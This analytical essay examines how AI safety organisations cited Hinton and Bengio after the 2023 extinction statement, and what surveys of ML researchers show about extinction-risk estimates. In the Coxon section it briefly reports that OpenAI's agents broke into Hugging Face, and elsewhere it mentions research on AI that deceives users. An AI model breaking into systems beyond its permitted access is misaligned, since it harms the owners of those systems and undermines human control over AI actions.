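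Even people who had long worried about extinction emphasized the executives who signed. In *AI #14*, a weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz was delighted that the heads of all three leading laboratories had signed. He also noted that "no one laughed" when a reporter raised the question at the White House, where the press secretary had laughed at it two months earlier. But Roose reported that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden the same month as the statement, so the White House had reasons to take the subject seriously that had little to do with Hinton or Bengio.

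The executives' names also made some people suspicious. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* attributed the statement to Big Tech and suggested that it was hype. Amir Hajian, who led data science at a Toronto AI company, told Brownell that the campaign looked like a way for large companies "to build a moat", because smaller competitors could not afford strict safety rules. This suspicion is harder to direct at Hinton, who had just left Google, or Bengio, who worked at a university. The organizers needed to reach both ML researchers and newspaper editors, and the two scientists' names probably mattered more to a skeptical researcher than to an editor.

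### Why people sign

Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert who lectures at Harvard, signed the statement and regretted it within days. On 1 June, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he thought AI belonged in the same category. Spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics seemed to him "a really low bar". The headlines surprised him, and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and should "also learn not to sign on to group statements".

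Schneier was careful about technology and familiar with the subject, and the statement was only 22 words long. He had already written in a 2018 book that AI worried him less than other security risks. By October, Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) was urging readers to look for the ideologies behind warnings about AI, and asking whether anyone should listen to "wealthy futurists" who discount climate change. His name was still on the Center for AI Safety's longer list.

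In his June post, Schneier quoted three commentators, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought most of the signers believed runaway AI was still some way off and would require a significant scientific advance. This was their opinion, and they had not surveyed anyone. Even if they were right, the signers could have been sincere, since a person can want to prepare early for a distant danger.

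For *Why They're Worried*, a course paper that was not peer reviewed, two MIT students asked people why they had signed the pause letter (Struckman and Kupiec 2023). The students emailed 143 people, including the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer connected to MIT. They received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews held mostly in late April and early May and the rest through short online forms. The interviewees approved how the paper presented them.

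Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about, and most were more concerned with misinformation, fraud, lost jobs or the power of a few companies. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". He said doomsday was "not upon us" and people had to deal with present dangers. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. The clearest exception was James Koppel, a software researcher, who argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity.

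Most had signed to get attention from developers, regulators or the public. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but that "given the main signatories" it could have an impact on the public. He gave other people's names as a reason for signing, but did not say they had changed his mind about the danger. Famous names can evidently attract signatures by making a letter more likely to be noticed. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". People who worry about speaking up use "cover" in much the same sense, though Reiner was referring to companies rather than individual researchers.

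The study is limited because only about a quarter of the people contacted responded, and signers with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The pause letter also covered several dangers, while the extinction statement was one line long, so the letter's signers had more ways to agree with only part of it. Vardi, for example, signed the letter despite disagreeing with almost every line.

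Still, at least two of the interviewees, Barto and the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola, also signed the statement. In his interview, Isola was most worried about a form of misuse, countries using AI in war. Barto was concerned that a system will optimize the objective people give it and that nobody knows in advance what it will come up with, which is an important part of the argument that AI could escape human control. Struckman and Kupiec did not quote either man on extinction, so the two men's signatures may have meant quite different things.

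Even a few signers like Schneier make a list harder to interpret. Suppose organizers ask 1,000 researchers to sign, and 200 of them seriously fear extinction. If 60% of those 200 and 5% of the others sign, the list has 120 people who fear extinction and 40 who do not, so a quarter of the signers do not hold the belief that readers will attribute to them. If 20% of the others sign, as might happen with a longer letter that covers more topics, the list has 160 people who do not fear extinction, more than the 120 who do. In both cases, 80 people who fear extinction have not signed.

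A signature is better evidence of what a person is willing to say than of what they believe. Steinhardt, Barto and Isola all let an organization publish their names under a sentence about human extinction, where colleagues could see them. For a worried doctoral student deciding whether to speak, knowing that such people would sign may have been enough. She could infer much less from a missing name, because some researchers never sign group statements and others, like Sutton, were never asked.

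## How safety organizations have cited Hinton and Bengio since 2023

Safety organizations kept using the list of signers long after the news coverage died down, because they could show it to anyone who thought extinction was a fringe worry. How much they relied on Hinton and Bengio depended on the audience, and sometimes varied between two documents from the same organization. An organization that needs the two men will probably name them early, and its message will be much less persuasive without their names.

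### MIRI stops hoarding credibility

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's nonprofit, had less need than almost anyone for Hinton's and Bengio's backing to talk openly about extinction. Yudkowsky had written in late 2021 that humanity's situation looked "incredibly grim", and he had told TIME's readers that everyone would die a month before the news of Hinton's departure.

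In January 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research. In its opening summary it named only one event, the release of ChatGPT, which it thought had helped to shift the Overton window "in a lot of groups". Further down it described a shift toward taking extinction seriously, "including within ML", and wrote that Hinton's and Bengio's public statements "seemed pivotal here". It gave the same credit to the Statement on AI Risk.

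MIRI said outright that the two men had changed the conversation among ML researchers. This was only an impression, but MIRI had aimed most of its outreach at technical people for years and was well placed to notice a change. It could also have been tempted to credit itself, and it did mention its own work when it discussed the general public. There it cited a podcast interview that Yudkowsky gave in February 2023 and his article that March, which was TIME's most visited page for a week.

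Hinton and Bengio were only part of the reason for MIRI's new strategy. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It had also found the public and policymakers surprisingly receptive. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened a Senate forum on AI by asking everyone for their p(doom). In response, MIRI shifted its focus to governments. ML researchers, whom it had spent years trying to reach, now appeared in its plans mainly as people who might influence policymakers.

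Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a note to the announcement. She wanted MIRI to give government advisers and company decision-makers stronger technical arguments, and to help create "more of an academic/research consensus on safety risks". Hinton and Bengio alone don't make a consensus, so her plan would have needed ML researchers, whom MIRI was making a lower priority.

MIRI's communications strategy (2024), published that May, did not mention Hinton or Bengio. Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to stay well within the Overton window and to "hoard status and credibility points". MIRI declined, writing, "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it." It thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that only the full message would persuade governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI.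 It wanted to win over officially recognized AI experts, but it did not expect to convince a large majority of them and did not think it had to.

MIRI's other reason was that too few people were being candid. It claimed that many employees of other organizations agreed with it in private, but in public "say the watered-down version of the message". It named nobody, so readers cannot check this. If this was true, some people employed in AI safety were still hiding their opinions a year after Hinton and Bengio had signed the statement, apparently for tactical reasons rather than from fear of ridicule. A famous scientist's warnings won't persuade a lobbyist to talk about extinction if she thinks doing so loses votes.

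Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* described the same division from outside. Cautious groups believed that moderation "keeps bridges open with academia, industry, government", while MIRI believed that the public was sick of hedged language. Both sides said they were only being honest, and each also thought its own style was better publicity.

At the end of 2024, MIRI summed up its case to donors in a few lines, including "Few scientists are candidly explaining this situation to policymakers or the public". By then, Hinton and Bengio had been explaining the danger to both groups for a year and a half. MIRI may have counted them among the few, or it may have thought they were still understating the problem.

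### What MIRI tells newcomers

MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the danger of AI for newcomers, cites Hinton and Bengio under the first of its key points. It describes them and Sutskever as the three most cited living scientists in AI, and notes that all three signed the Statement on AI Risk. It then quotes Hinton twice, once saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and once putting the existential risk at more than 50%. It later gives the estimate of MIRI's own leaders, "upward of 90%" unless governments act aggressively and soon.

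Citing Hinton can persuade a newcomer that extinction deserves attention, but it cannot support an estimate as high as 90%. A reader who starts at 15%, the middle of Hinton's usual range, puts the odds of catastrophe at about 1 to 6. To bring that reader to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, MIRI's own arguments would have to multiply the odds by about 50. Starting from 50%, Hinton's own estimate, they would have to multiply them by only 9, so it matters which figure MIRI quotes. MIRI printed both but left out Hinton's explanation that he usually gives a lower figure than his own because other people think the risk is smaller.

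Later in *The Problem*, MIRI makes better use of Hinton by quoting an interview in which he said that engineers design only the learning algorithm, which then produces complicated networks that nobody fully understands. This is a claim about neural networks, and few people are better qualified to make it.

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put MIRI's case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book opens with the Statement on AI Risk, and a page of its online supplement, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, quotes eleven signers on the chance of disaster, with Hinton first and Bengio second. This time Yudkowsky and Soares give only Hinton's higher figure, which they label a personal estimate. They give Bengio's figure as about 20% and add his plea for someone to convince him that he shouldn't worry.

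After collecting these numbers, the two men warn against relying on them. They call a single probability "defeatist" because it doesn't distinguish an unavoidable disaster from one that people could have prevented but didn't. They also complain that people in Silicon Valley trade such figures "a bit like baseball cards". In a footnote they correct Hinton, who had said in a video that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident. They evidently still want to cite Hinton in support of their view that the danger is serious, even though he misstated what one of them believes.

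The publisher's 2025 description also begins with the 2023 statement, signed by "hundreds of AI luminaries", and introduces Yudkowsky and Soares as "two signatories of that letter". Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for two decades, mostly without support from anyone of Hinton's standing, and his publisher now recommended him to readers as someone who had signed the same statement as famous scientists.

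Bengio wrote in a blurb for the book that Yudkowsky and Soares had outlined "a thought-provoking scenario" that could help "surface critical risks and questions". He did not say that he agreed with them, which someone glancing at the cover could easily miss. Another endorser, the retired general Jack Shanahan, wrote that he was skeptical that AI was on course to cause human extinction, though he admitted this might be a failure of imagination.

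Elsewhere in the supplement, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares answers people who think campaigners should talk about lost jobs or bioterrorism instead. His case for candor does not depend on Hinton or Bengio. He argues that audiences notice when a speaker raises an issue he considers secondary, and that measures against deepfakes would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. He also thinks there may be too little time to bring people round gradually. He recalls dinners at which guests worried about AI brought up terrorists, only for an elected official to reply that he was more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe everyone out.

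Soares cites the reactions of former officials and national security specialists as support. One is Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, whom he introduces as a "Nobel laureate". Bernanke's prize was in economics, so it isn't evidence that he knows about AI, but it may still impress readers.

Yudkowsky and Soares cited Hinton and Bengio, and the statement both men signed, to persuade strangers to start reading. The argument of the book and its supplement doesn't depend on either man, since it concerns how companies train AI systems and what such systems would do.

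### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants governments to ban superintelligence, openly says it needs other people's authority. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the British and devolved parliaments. Most knew AI only from occasionally using a program such as ChatGPT.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that if she opens a meeting by simply saying that AI poses an extinction risk, the lawmaker asks how, and she has to make the whole case herself. She says she lacks "the authority or perceived credibility" to do this convincingly. So that the claim is "not just coming from a stranger," she quotes the Statement on AI Risk, hands over the list of signers, explains who Hinton and Bengio are, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic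 and Google DeepMind.

Next she tells the lawmaker that she too was surprised by who had signed, and wondered what was worrying them. She waits until then to explain how companies build AI and why it might escape their control. The lawmaker has a reason to listen to an unfamiliar argument for the rest of a 45-minute meeting, without having to accept the danger on Hinton's word.

Many politicians evidently don't recognize Hinton's and Bengio's names, since she has to explain who they are. She remembers lawmakers noticing one signer on their own, Bill Gates. At a machine learning conference, everyone would know Hinton's work, and many would wonder what Gates knew about the subject.

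The two scientists are more useful when a lawmaker suspects company heads of exaggerating the danger to attract investors. García Martínez calls this "a fair concern". She replies that Hinton and Bengio have given the same warning, that Hinton quit Google to speak out, and that some employees of AI companies were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to criticize them. Without Hinton and Bengio, she could still cite the employees, but not the most eminent people on the list who do not run companies.

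She also cites Bengio indirectly. To show that loss of control is a respectable concern, she quotes a speech by Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, at the 2025 Munich Security Conference. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, "led by Yoshua Bengio", and said that people must avoid losing control of advanced AI "at all costs". A member of parliament who hears this may count Kyle and Bengio as two independent authorities, although Kyle was relying on the report Bengio led.

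One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly, though people had told the group that no politician would endorse such strong wording. The names may have contributed, but she had no comparison group of lawmakers whose meetings opened without the list. Those who accepted an invitation to discuss AI may also have been unusually interested in the subject. She also brought them opinion polls, newspaper articles, research on AI systems that deceive their users, and comparisons with the safety rules for bridges and aircraft, any of which could have persuaded them.

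The campaign has grown since. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an evaluation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, ControlAI reported 125 supporters in the British parliaments by 5 May 2026. Two House of Lords debates and a cross-party amendment to a government bill had followed. ControlAI (2026) said in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices.

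### Titles in place of names

The statement that the British politicians signed, in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, begins with "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies" and does not name Hinton, Bengio or any of the others. Hinton's Nobel Prize is more useful than his name with politicians who don't know who he is.

Calling the signers Nobel laureates is slightly misleading about the order of events. García Martínez tells lawmakers that Nobel Prize winners signed in 2023, but Hinton did not win his prize until October 2024, more than 16 months after the statement came out. Hassabis, the other signer whom ControlAI identifies as a laureate, won his that same month, and both prizes were for other work. A politician might wrongly suppose that two people who were already Nobel laureates had risked their reputations on the warning. Both men are still eminent, so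 the claim is substantially right.

*What is AI Extinction Risk?*, on ControlAI's website for the general public, shows six of the people who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Altman and Hassabis come first, then Hinton and Bengio, each labeled "Godfather of AI", and then Gates and Amodei. The Center for AI Safety had put Hinton and Bengio at the top of its list and its press release. ControlAI seems to have judged that ordinary visitors would be more struck by Altman, who runs the company behind ChatGPT. It then features a large quotation from Hinton on how superhuman AI might be only a few years away.

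ControlAI uses the same few words about prizewinners, scientists and company heads in its campaigns in other countries, but attributes different statements to them. The German version of its *Campaign Statement* also calls on Canada to negotiate an international agreement, presumably because somebody adapted it from a Canadian version.

| Text | What the signers or experts are supposed to have said |
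|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, the 2023 statement itself | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" |
| ControlAI, British campaign | The same, almost word for word |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, publisher's description | AI "poses a serious risk of human extinction" |
| ControlAI, report on its results | "superintelligence poses an extinction risk for humanity" |
| ControlAI, German campaign | AI "poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war" |

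The signers endorsed a priority without saying how large the risk was. They also did not mention superintelligence, the only kind of AI that ControlAI wants to prohibit. Hinton and Bengio would probably accept most of these paraphrases, because they have said similar things elsewhere. Bruce Schneier, who signed the statement without believing that AI could cause human extinction, would not. An organization that replaces the statement with a summary of what "experts" believe attributes the opinions of the most worried signers to all of them.

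### Other campaigns

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of powerful AI, uses the names more conventionally. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* lists people who have warned of the danger, beginning with Stuart Russell, whom it introduces as the writer of the leading AI textbook, followed by Bengio, Stephen Hawking and Hinton. It quotes the line from Bengio's essay on rogue AI that a ban on powerful autonomous systems would be "a good start". PauseAI thus cites him in support of its demand as well as its fears. It could not have cited the statement for that demand, because the signers had not agreed on any remedy.

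Hinton has said that warning people about AI was only one of his reasons for leaving Google. PauseAI, however, tells readers that he "left Google to warn people of AI", and García Martínez gives lawmakers much the same account. Their version is compelling because it suggests that he made a sacrifice for his opinion.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, asking for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The institute's president, Tegmark, had used Hinton's and Bengio's names in an email subject line to recruit a signer in 2023. The Daily Beast also led with the two men in its 2025 headline, *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*, whereas most reporters in 2023 had put company heads first. In a comment on the new statement, Bengio said that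 AI systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks "within just a few years". Russell, who also commented, denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

By now writers could name Hinton and Bengio to preempt the objection that fears of extinction came from outsiders. ML researchers had dismissed such fears for that reason a decade earlier. In a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense and security institute, the writer says that the scientists warning of extinction are "neither outsiders nor doom mongers", and immediately names the two men. Naming them answers that objection, but the writer still has to explain why the two scientists are right.

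*Will AI kill everyone?*, a video about the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, is fairer than most. It explains the prize, describes Hinton's departure from Google, and quotes Bengio's definition of a rogue AI. It also includes LeCun, who called people with such fears professional scaremongers, so viewers learn that one of the three prizewinners disagrees. ControlAI's row of portraits does not show this. Viewers who decide by counting experts will still side with Hinton and Bengio, two to one, but that count is a poor reason to believe a claim about humanity's future.

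The Center for AI Safety has also recommended texts with different tones. Its page *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters*, written for people who have finished that book, describes Yudkowsky and Soares's work as a distillation of decades of research on why superintelligence would lead to extinction. The page's reading list puts this blunt book next to the center's own university-level textbook on AI safety, ethics and society.

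Because all these groups cite the same two people, their audiences may overestimate how many independent warnings they have heard. Suppose a politician thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is gravely dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19, and that a scientist like Hinton is twice as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real. Hinton's warning doubles her odds to 2 to 19. Bengio's doubles them again to 4 to 19, or about 17%, if he formed his opinion independently. If she hears about both men from four organizations and counts eight separate warnings, she doubles her original odds eight times, to 256 to 19, and becomes 93% certain. The repetition gave her no new evidence, and her estimate should be a little below 17% because Hinton and Bengio had discussed the problem with each other.

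### Hard to dismiss, and dismissed anyway

Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* excerpts an MIT Technology Review interview in which Hinton said that the biggest change in recent years was that some of those warning of the danger were now "hard to dismiss". He gave the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The two had traveled to China together and explained the danger to the Communist Party's secretary in Shanghai, who Hinton thought had understood it.

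In 2025, a journalist conducted 20 interviews with people who study or campaign for AI safety, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users and investors had begun to talk of a bubble. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent human-level AI a harmful distraction. By then Hinton had won the Nobel Prize, and Bengio had led a scientific review for 30 governments. Their standing may have made it harder to call the subject crazy, but officials still called it wrong once the technology seemed to be slowing down.

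Most interviewees said they now expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had a year before, but none of the best-known had given up the warning. Russell said the warning "isn't about imminence". An apparent slowdown in progress can still make safety organizations less persuasive, because Soares gives the shortage of time as a reason for speaking bluntly and ControlAI uses Hinton's shortened forecast to make the danger feel close.

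### Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, his post on X had more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported him, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account.

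Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post with those of earlier researchers who had left over safety. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in two days. Leike was more senior, but Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as his. Few people outside the field would have recognized any of these names, and no Nobel or Turing Award winner had started the discussion.

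Lichtenberg's main explanation is that people had become angry with AI companies for other reasons. When Hinton left Google in 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and hardly anyone was protesting against data centers. By September 2026, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried that data centers would raise their electricity bills, and polls found more than 70% opposed to having one built nearby. Lichtenberg argues that Hinton's warning had to work "entirely on its own persuasive merits", whereas Coxon's reached people who already distrusted the industry.

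This is plausible but hard to test. Lichtenberg dates the turn in public opinion to February and March 2026, the same months in which Sharma's warning attracted little attention. Coxon also had the support of a senior colleague who still worked at the company he was criticizing, and his post came two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Any of these could have made a difference. Lichtenberg also carelessly attaches Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% to his departure from Google in May 2023, when Hinton was not giving that range.

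Chance may have mattered too. Lichtenberg cites the theory of information cascades, in which people sensibly copy those who went before them. Suppose that everyone judges a warning correctly 70% of the time, and the first two people to read it both call it credible. The third has doubts but defers to the two opinions against hers, and everyone after her is in the same position. A thousand endorsements may then reflect only two people's judgment, and there was a 9% chance at the start that both would be wrong. Because people in a cascade change what they believe, an observer can learn much less from their number than from the number of junior researchers in the earlier example, who began to say what they already believed.

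Views of a post are even weaker evidence, because many people looked at Coxon's post to disagree with it. Axios reported that some regarded Hubinger's support as "fear marketing" before Anthropic sold shares to the public. But politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence.

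Axios then reassured its readers that Hubinger's opinion was not new by citing Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%, followed by estimates from Musk and Amodei. The BBC asked Hinton himself, and Semafor reported his answer under a headline about top AI pioneers reaffirming the warning. Hubinger, who is younger than Hinton, had spoken first this time, and journalists asked Hinton whether Hubinger was being sensible. If the permission account is right, junior researchers in 2023 had needed Hinton to speak before they could.

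Semafor's other pioneer was Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and was joining OpenAI's board to work on reducing it. His agreement is in one respect more informative than Hinton's, because he had become more worried, while Hinton was repeating an estimate he had given for two years. Christiano also knew technical alignment research far better than most of the people campaigners usually cite.

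According to Axios, the public was shocked to learn that leading AI researchers "routinely debate and calculate the risk of human extinction". The subject had therefore become ordinary, at least among safety researchers at the large companies, before Coxon resigned. Neither he nor Hubinger is reported to have thanked Hinton or Bengio for this. They may have benefited from the change without thinking about it, because people who enter a field after an argument has been settled rarely know who settled it.

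Politicians still wanted famous speakers. Stan reported that Bernie Sanders promised senators "some of the leading experts in the world" for his private briefing the following week. The three announced speakers included Hinton but not Coxon.

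## Surveys of researchers and experiments on who gives the warning

Coxon, Hubinger and the signers of the 2023 statement all spoke under their own names. Most ML researchers have never spoken publicly about extinction, and the best evidence of their views comes from surveys that publish answers anonymously. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of these. It surveyed researchers in 2016, in the summer before ChatGPT came out, five months after Hinton left Google, and in December 2024. If Hinton's and Bengio's warnings changed many researchers' minds about the danger, estimates of the risk should be higher in the last two surveys.

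### Three surveys of conference authors

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 surveys together in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022 they invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading ML conferences. In 2023 they added authors from four more venues but kept nearly all the questions the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

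AI Impacts published the third survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, when its data were already more than 18 months old. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts had emailed 19,874 authors from the same six venues, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

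In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked each respondent about extinction in two ways. First, it asked them to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Respondents also received one of several direct questions. The main version asked how likely they thought it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to a comparably "permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A second version asked about the same outcomes caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third, introduced in 2023, added a 100-year limit to the main version.

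| Survey | Respondents (response rate) | Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2022 | 738 (17%) | "Extremely bad" outcome | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | "Extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Extinction or disempowerment, main version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
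| December 2024 | 1,580 (10%) | Extinction or disempowerment, all three versions | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

Only 149 people answered the main direct question in 2022, so the "extremely bad" question gives a much better comparison with 2023. On that question, researchers became less worried during the year of the warnings. The median stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016, but the mean fell, and the share giving 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. With this many answers, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the drop in that share. Respondents also put less probability on extremely good outcomes.

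Part of the fall may be due to differences in who finished the surveys. Of the people who started, 73% finished in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. If those who dropped out in 2022 were less interested in the future of AI, and interested people worry more, the 2022 figure was too high. The safest conclusion would then be that the estimates did not rise.

### Why the median doubled by 2024

The rise in the median from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 exaggerates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. In 2023, 47% of respondents to the main question gave 10% or more, so the middle respondent, whose answer is the median, fell just outside that group and had answered 5%. In 2024 the share was 51%, which put the middle respondent just inside the group. The three direct questions combined also give about 47% for 2023. A shift of four or five researchers in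 every hundred from below 10% to 10% or above was enough to double the median.

The mean for the main question increased less dramatically, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers disagree so widely that this is hard to distinguish from chance. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares chatbots' answers with those of the 2023 respondents, the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If the spread was similar in 2024 and about half of the respondents again got the main question, the standard error of the difference is

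√(23²/1,321 + 23²/745) ≈ 1.05 points

The 2.1-point increase is about twice this, which puts it at the conventional boundary between a real change and noise. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles for 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

The surveys were capable of detecting a change of mind, since they found one about when machines would outperform people at every task. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected an even chance of this moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six. By December 2024 it was 2042. Hinton and Bengio had shortened their own forecasts in early 2023, so many of their colleagues evidently made the same change at about the same time, but without becoming noticeably more afraid, as the two men had.

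Their support for safety research also grew mostly before the warnings. The share of respondents who thought society should give it higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. This is consistent with Krueger's recollection that the field accepted alignment as a technical problem in the years before ChatGPT.

### From what researchers believe to what they say

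A simple calculation shows what the surveys imply about speech:

researchers who speak = all researchers × share who are worried × share of the worried who speak

If "worried" means giving at least a 10% chance of extinction or something as bad, the share of researchers who were worried rose from 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. That alone would increase the number of speakers by about 9%. If the number doubled, the share of worried researchers who speak must have grown by about 84%. From 2022 to 2023, the worried share on the "extremely bad" question fell by about a fifth, so a doubling over that period would require an even larger change, with worried researchers becoming two and a half times as likely to speak.

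The doubling is only an illustration, but public statements clearly became much more common in 2023. Hundreds of people signed a sentence about extinction in May, yet the anonymous estimates that October were no higher than in the summer of 2022. The main change that year was therefore in what researchers were willing or had the opportunity to say, as the permission account predicts.

More researchers were also worried than said so publicly. Even if everyone who ignored the 2023 survey invitation would have answered 0%, which is very unlikely, about 1,300 of the people AI Impacts contacted would have put the risk at 10% or more. The extinction statement had a little over 350 signatories when it came out, including some executives. But nobody had asked most of the 1,300 to sign, and the last term in the calculation depends on invitations from organizers and reporters as well as on courage.

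By 2026, researchers were giving their estimates of extinction risk on camera. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about 50%. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledged that safety teams were overrepresented, so the videos don't show how widespread such opinions are.

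The surveys show that Nanda's estimate was not unusual. It was the median answer of conference authors in December 2024, although their question also included disempowerment. When Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, the Los Angeles Times asked in a headline, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Almost two years earlier, half the surveyed authors had given figures of at least 10%, though for a longer period and a broader range of outcomes.

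The surveys give less support to the idea that Hinton's and Bengio's reputations persuaded other ML researchers. A respondent in October 2023 had probably heard that the two most famous people in the field now feared for humanity's survival. If she had treated this as strong evidence, her estimate of the risk should have gone up.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Researchers' estimates of the risk did not jump between 2022 and 2023. Comparing the two years cannot separate Hinton's effect from GPT-4's, but that would be a more serious problem if there were an increase to explain. If Hinton persuaded many researchers, something else must have reassured about as many. This is possible, since ChatGPT impressed some people and made ridiculous mistakes in front of others, and LeCun was publicly telling his colleagues not to worry.

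The small increase by December 2024 is harder to interpret. Hinton had won his Nobel Prize that autumn, and the position paper by Bengio, Hinton and others had appeared in *Science*. But AI systems had also improved for another year, and researchers expected human-level machines five years sooner than in the previous survey. Expecting the same danger sooner could by itself have led them to take it more seriously.

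AI Impacts also surveys different people each time, so its results can't show whether a stable average hides opposite changes of opinion. For example, Hinton could have alarmed researchers who admired him and annoyed those tired of newspaper stories about killer robots. The four venues added in 2023 seem to have made little difference, since the NeurIPS and ICML authors in that year's sample gave much the same answers as everyone else.

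Nonresponse is a greater worry. After Grace (2024) summarized the second survey in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI might never have opened the survey. Grace and colleagues had tried to prevent this by paying participants and revealing little about the subject in advance. They found that most groups replied at similar rates. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which suggests that the sample was not full of committed campaigners.

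But a small imbalance in who replied could account for the whole change by 2024. Suppose that in both years 40% of the invited researchers would have given 10% or more. If these people were 1.33 times as likely to reply as the others, the survey would find 47%. If the ratio then rose to 1.56, it would find 51%, though nobody had changed their mind. The response rate dropped from 15% to 10%, which leaves more room for this error. The absence of some researchers may also have lowered the result. According to Portfolio, the team that ran the survey thought that researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The safety staff there include some of the most alarmed people in the field.

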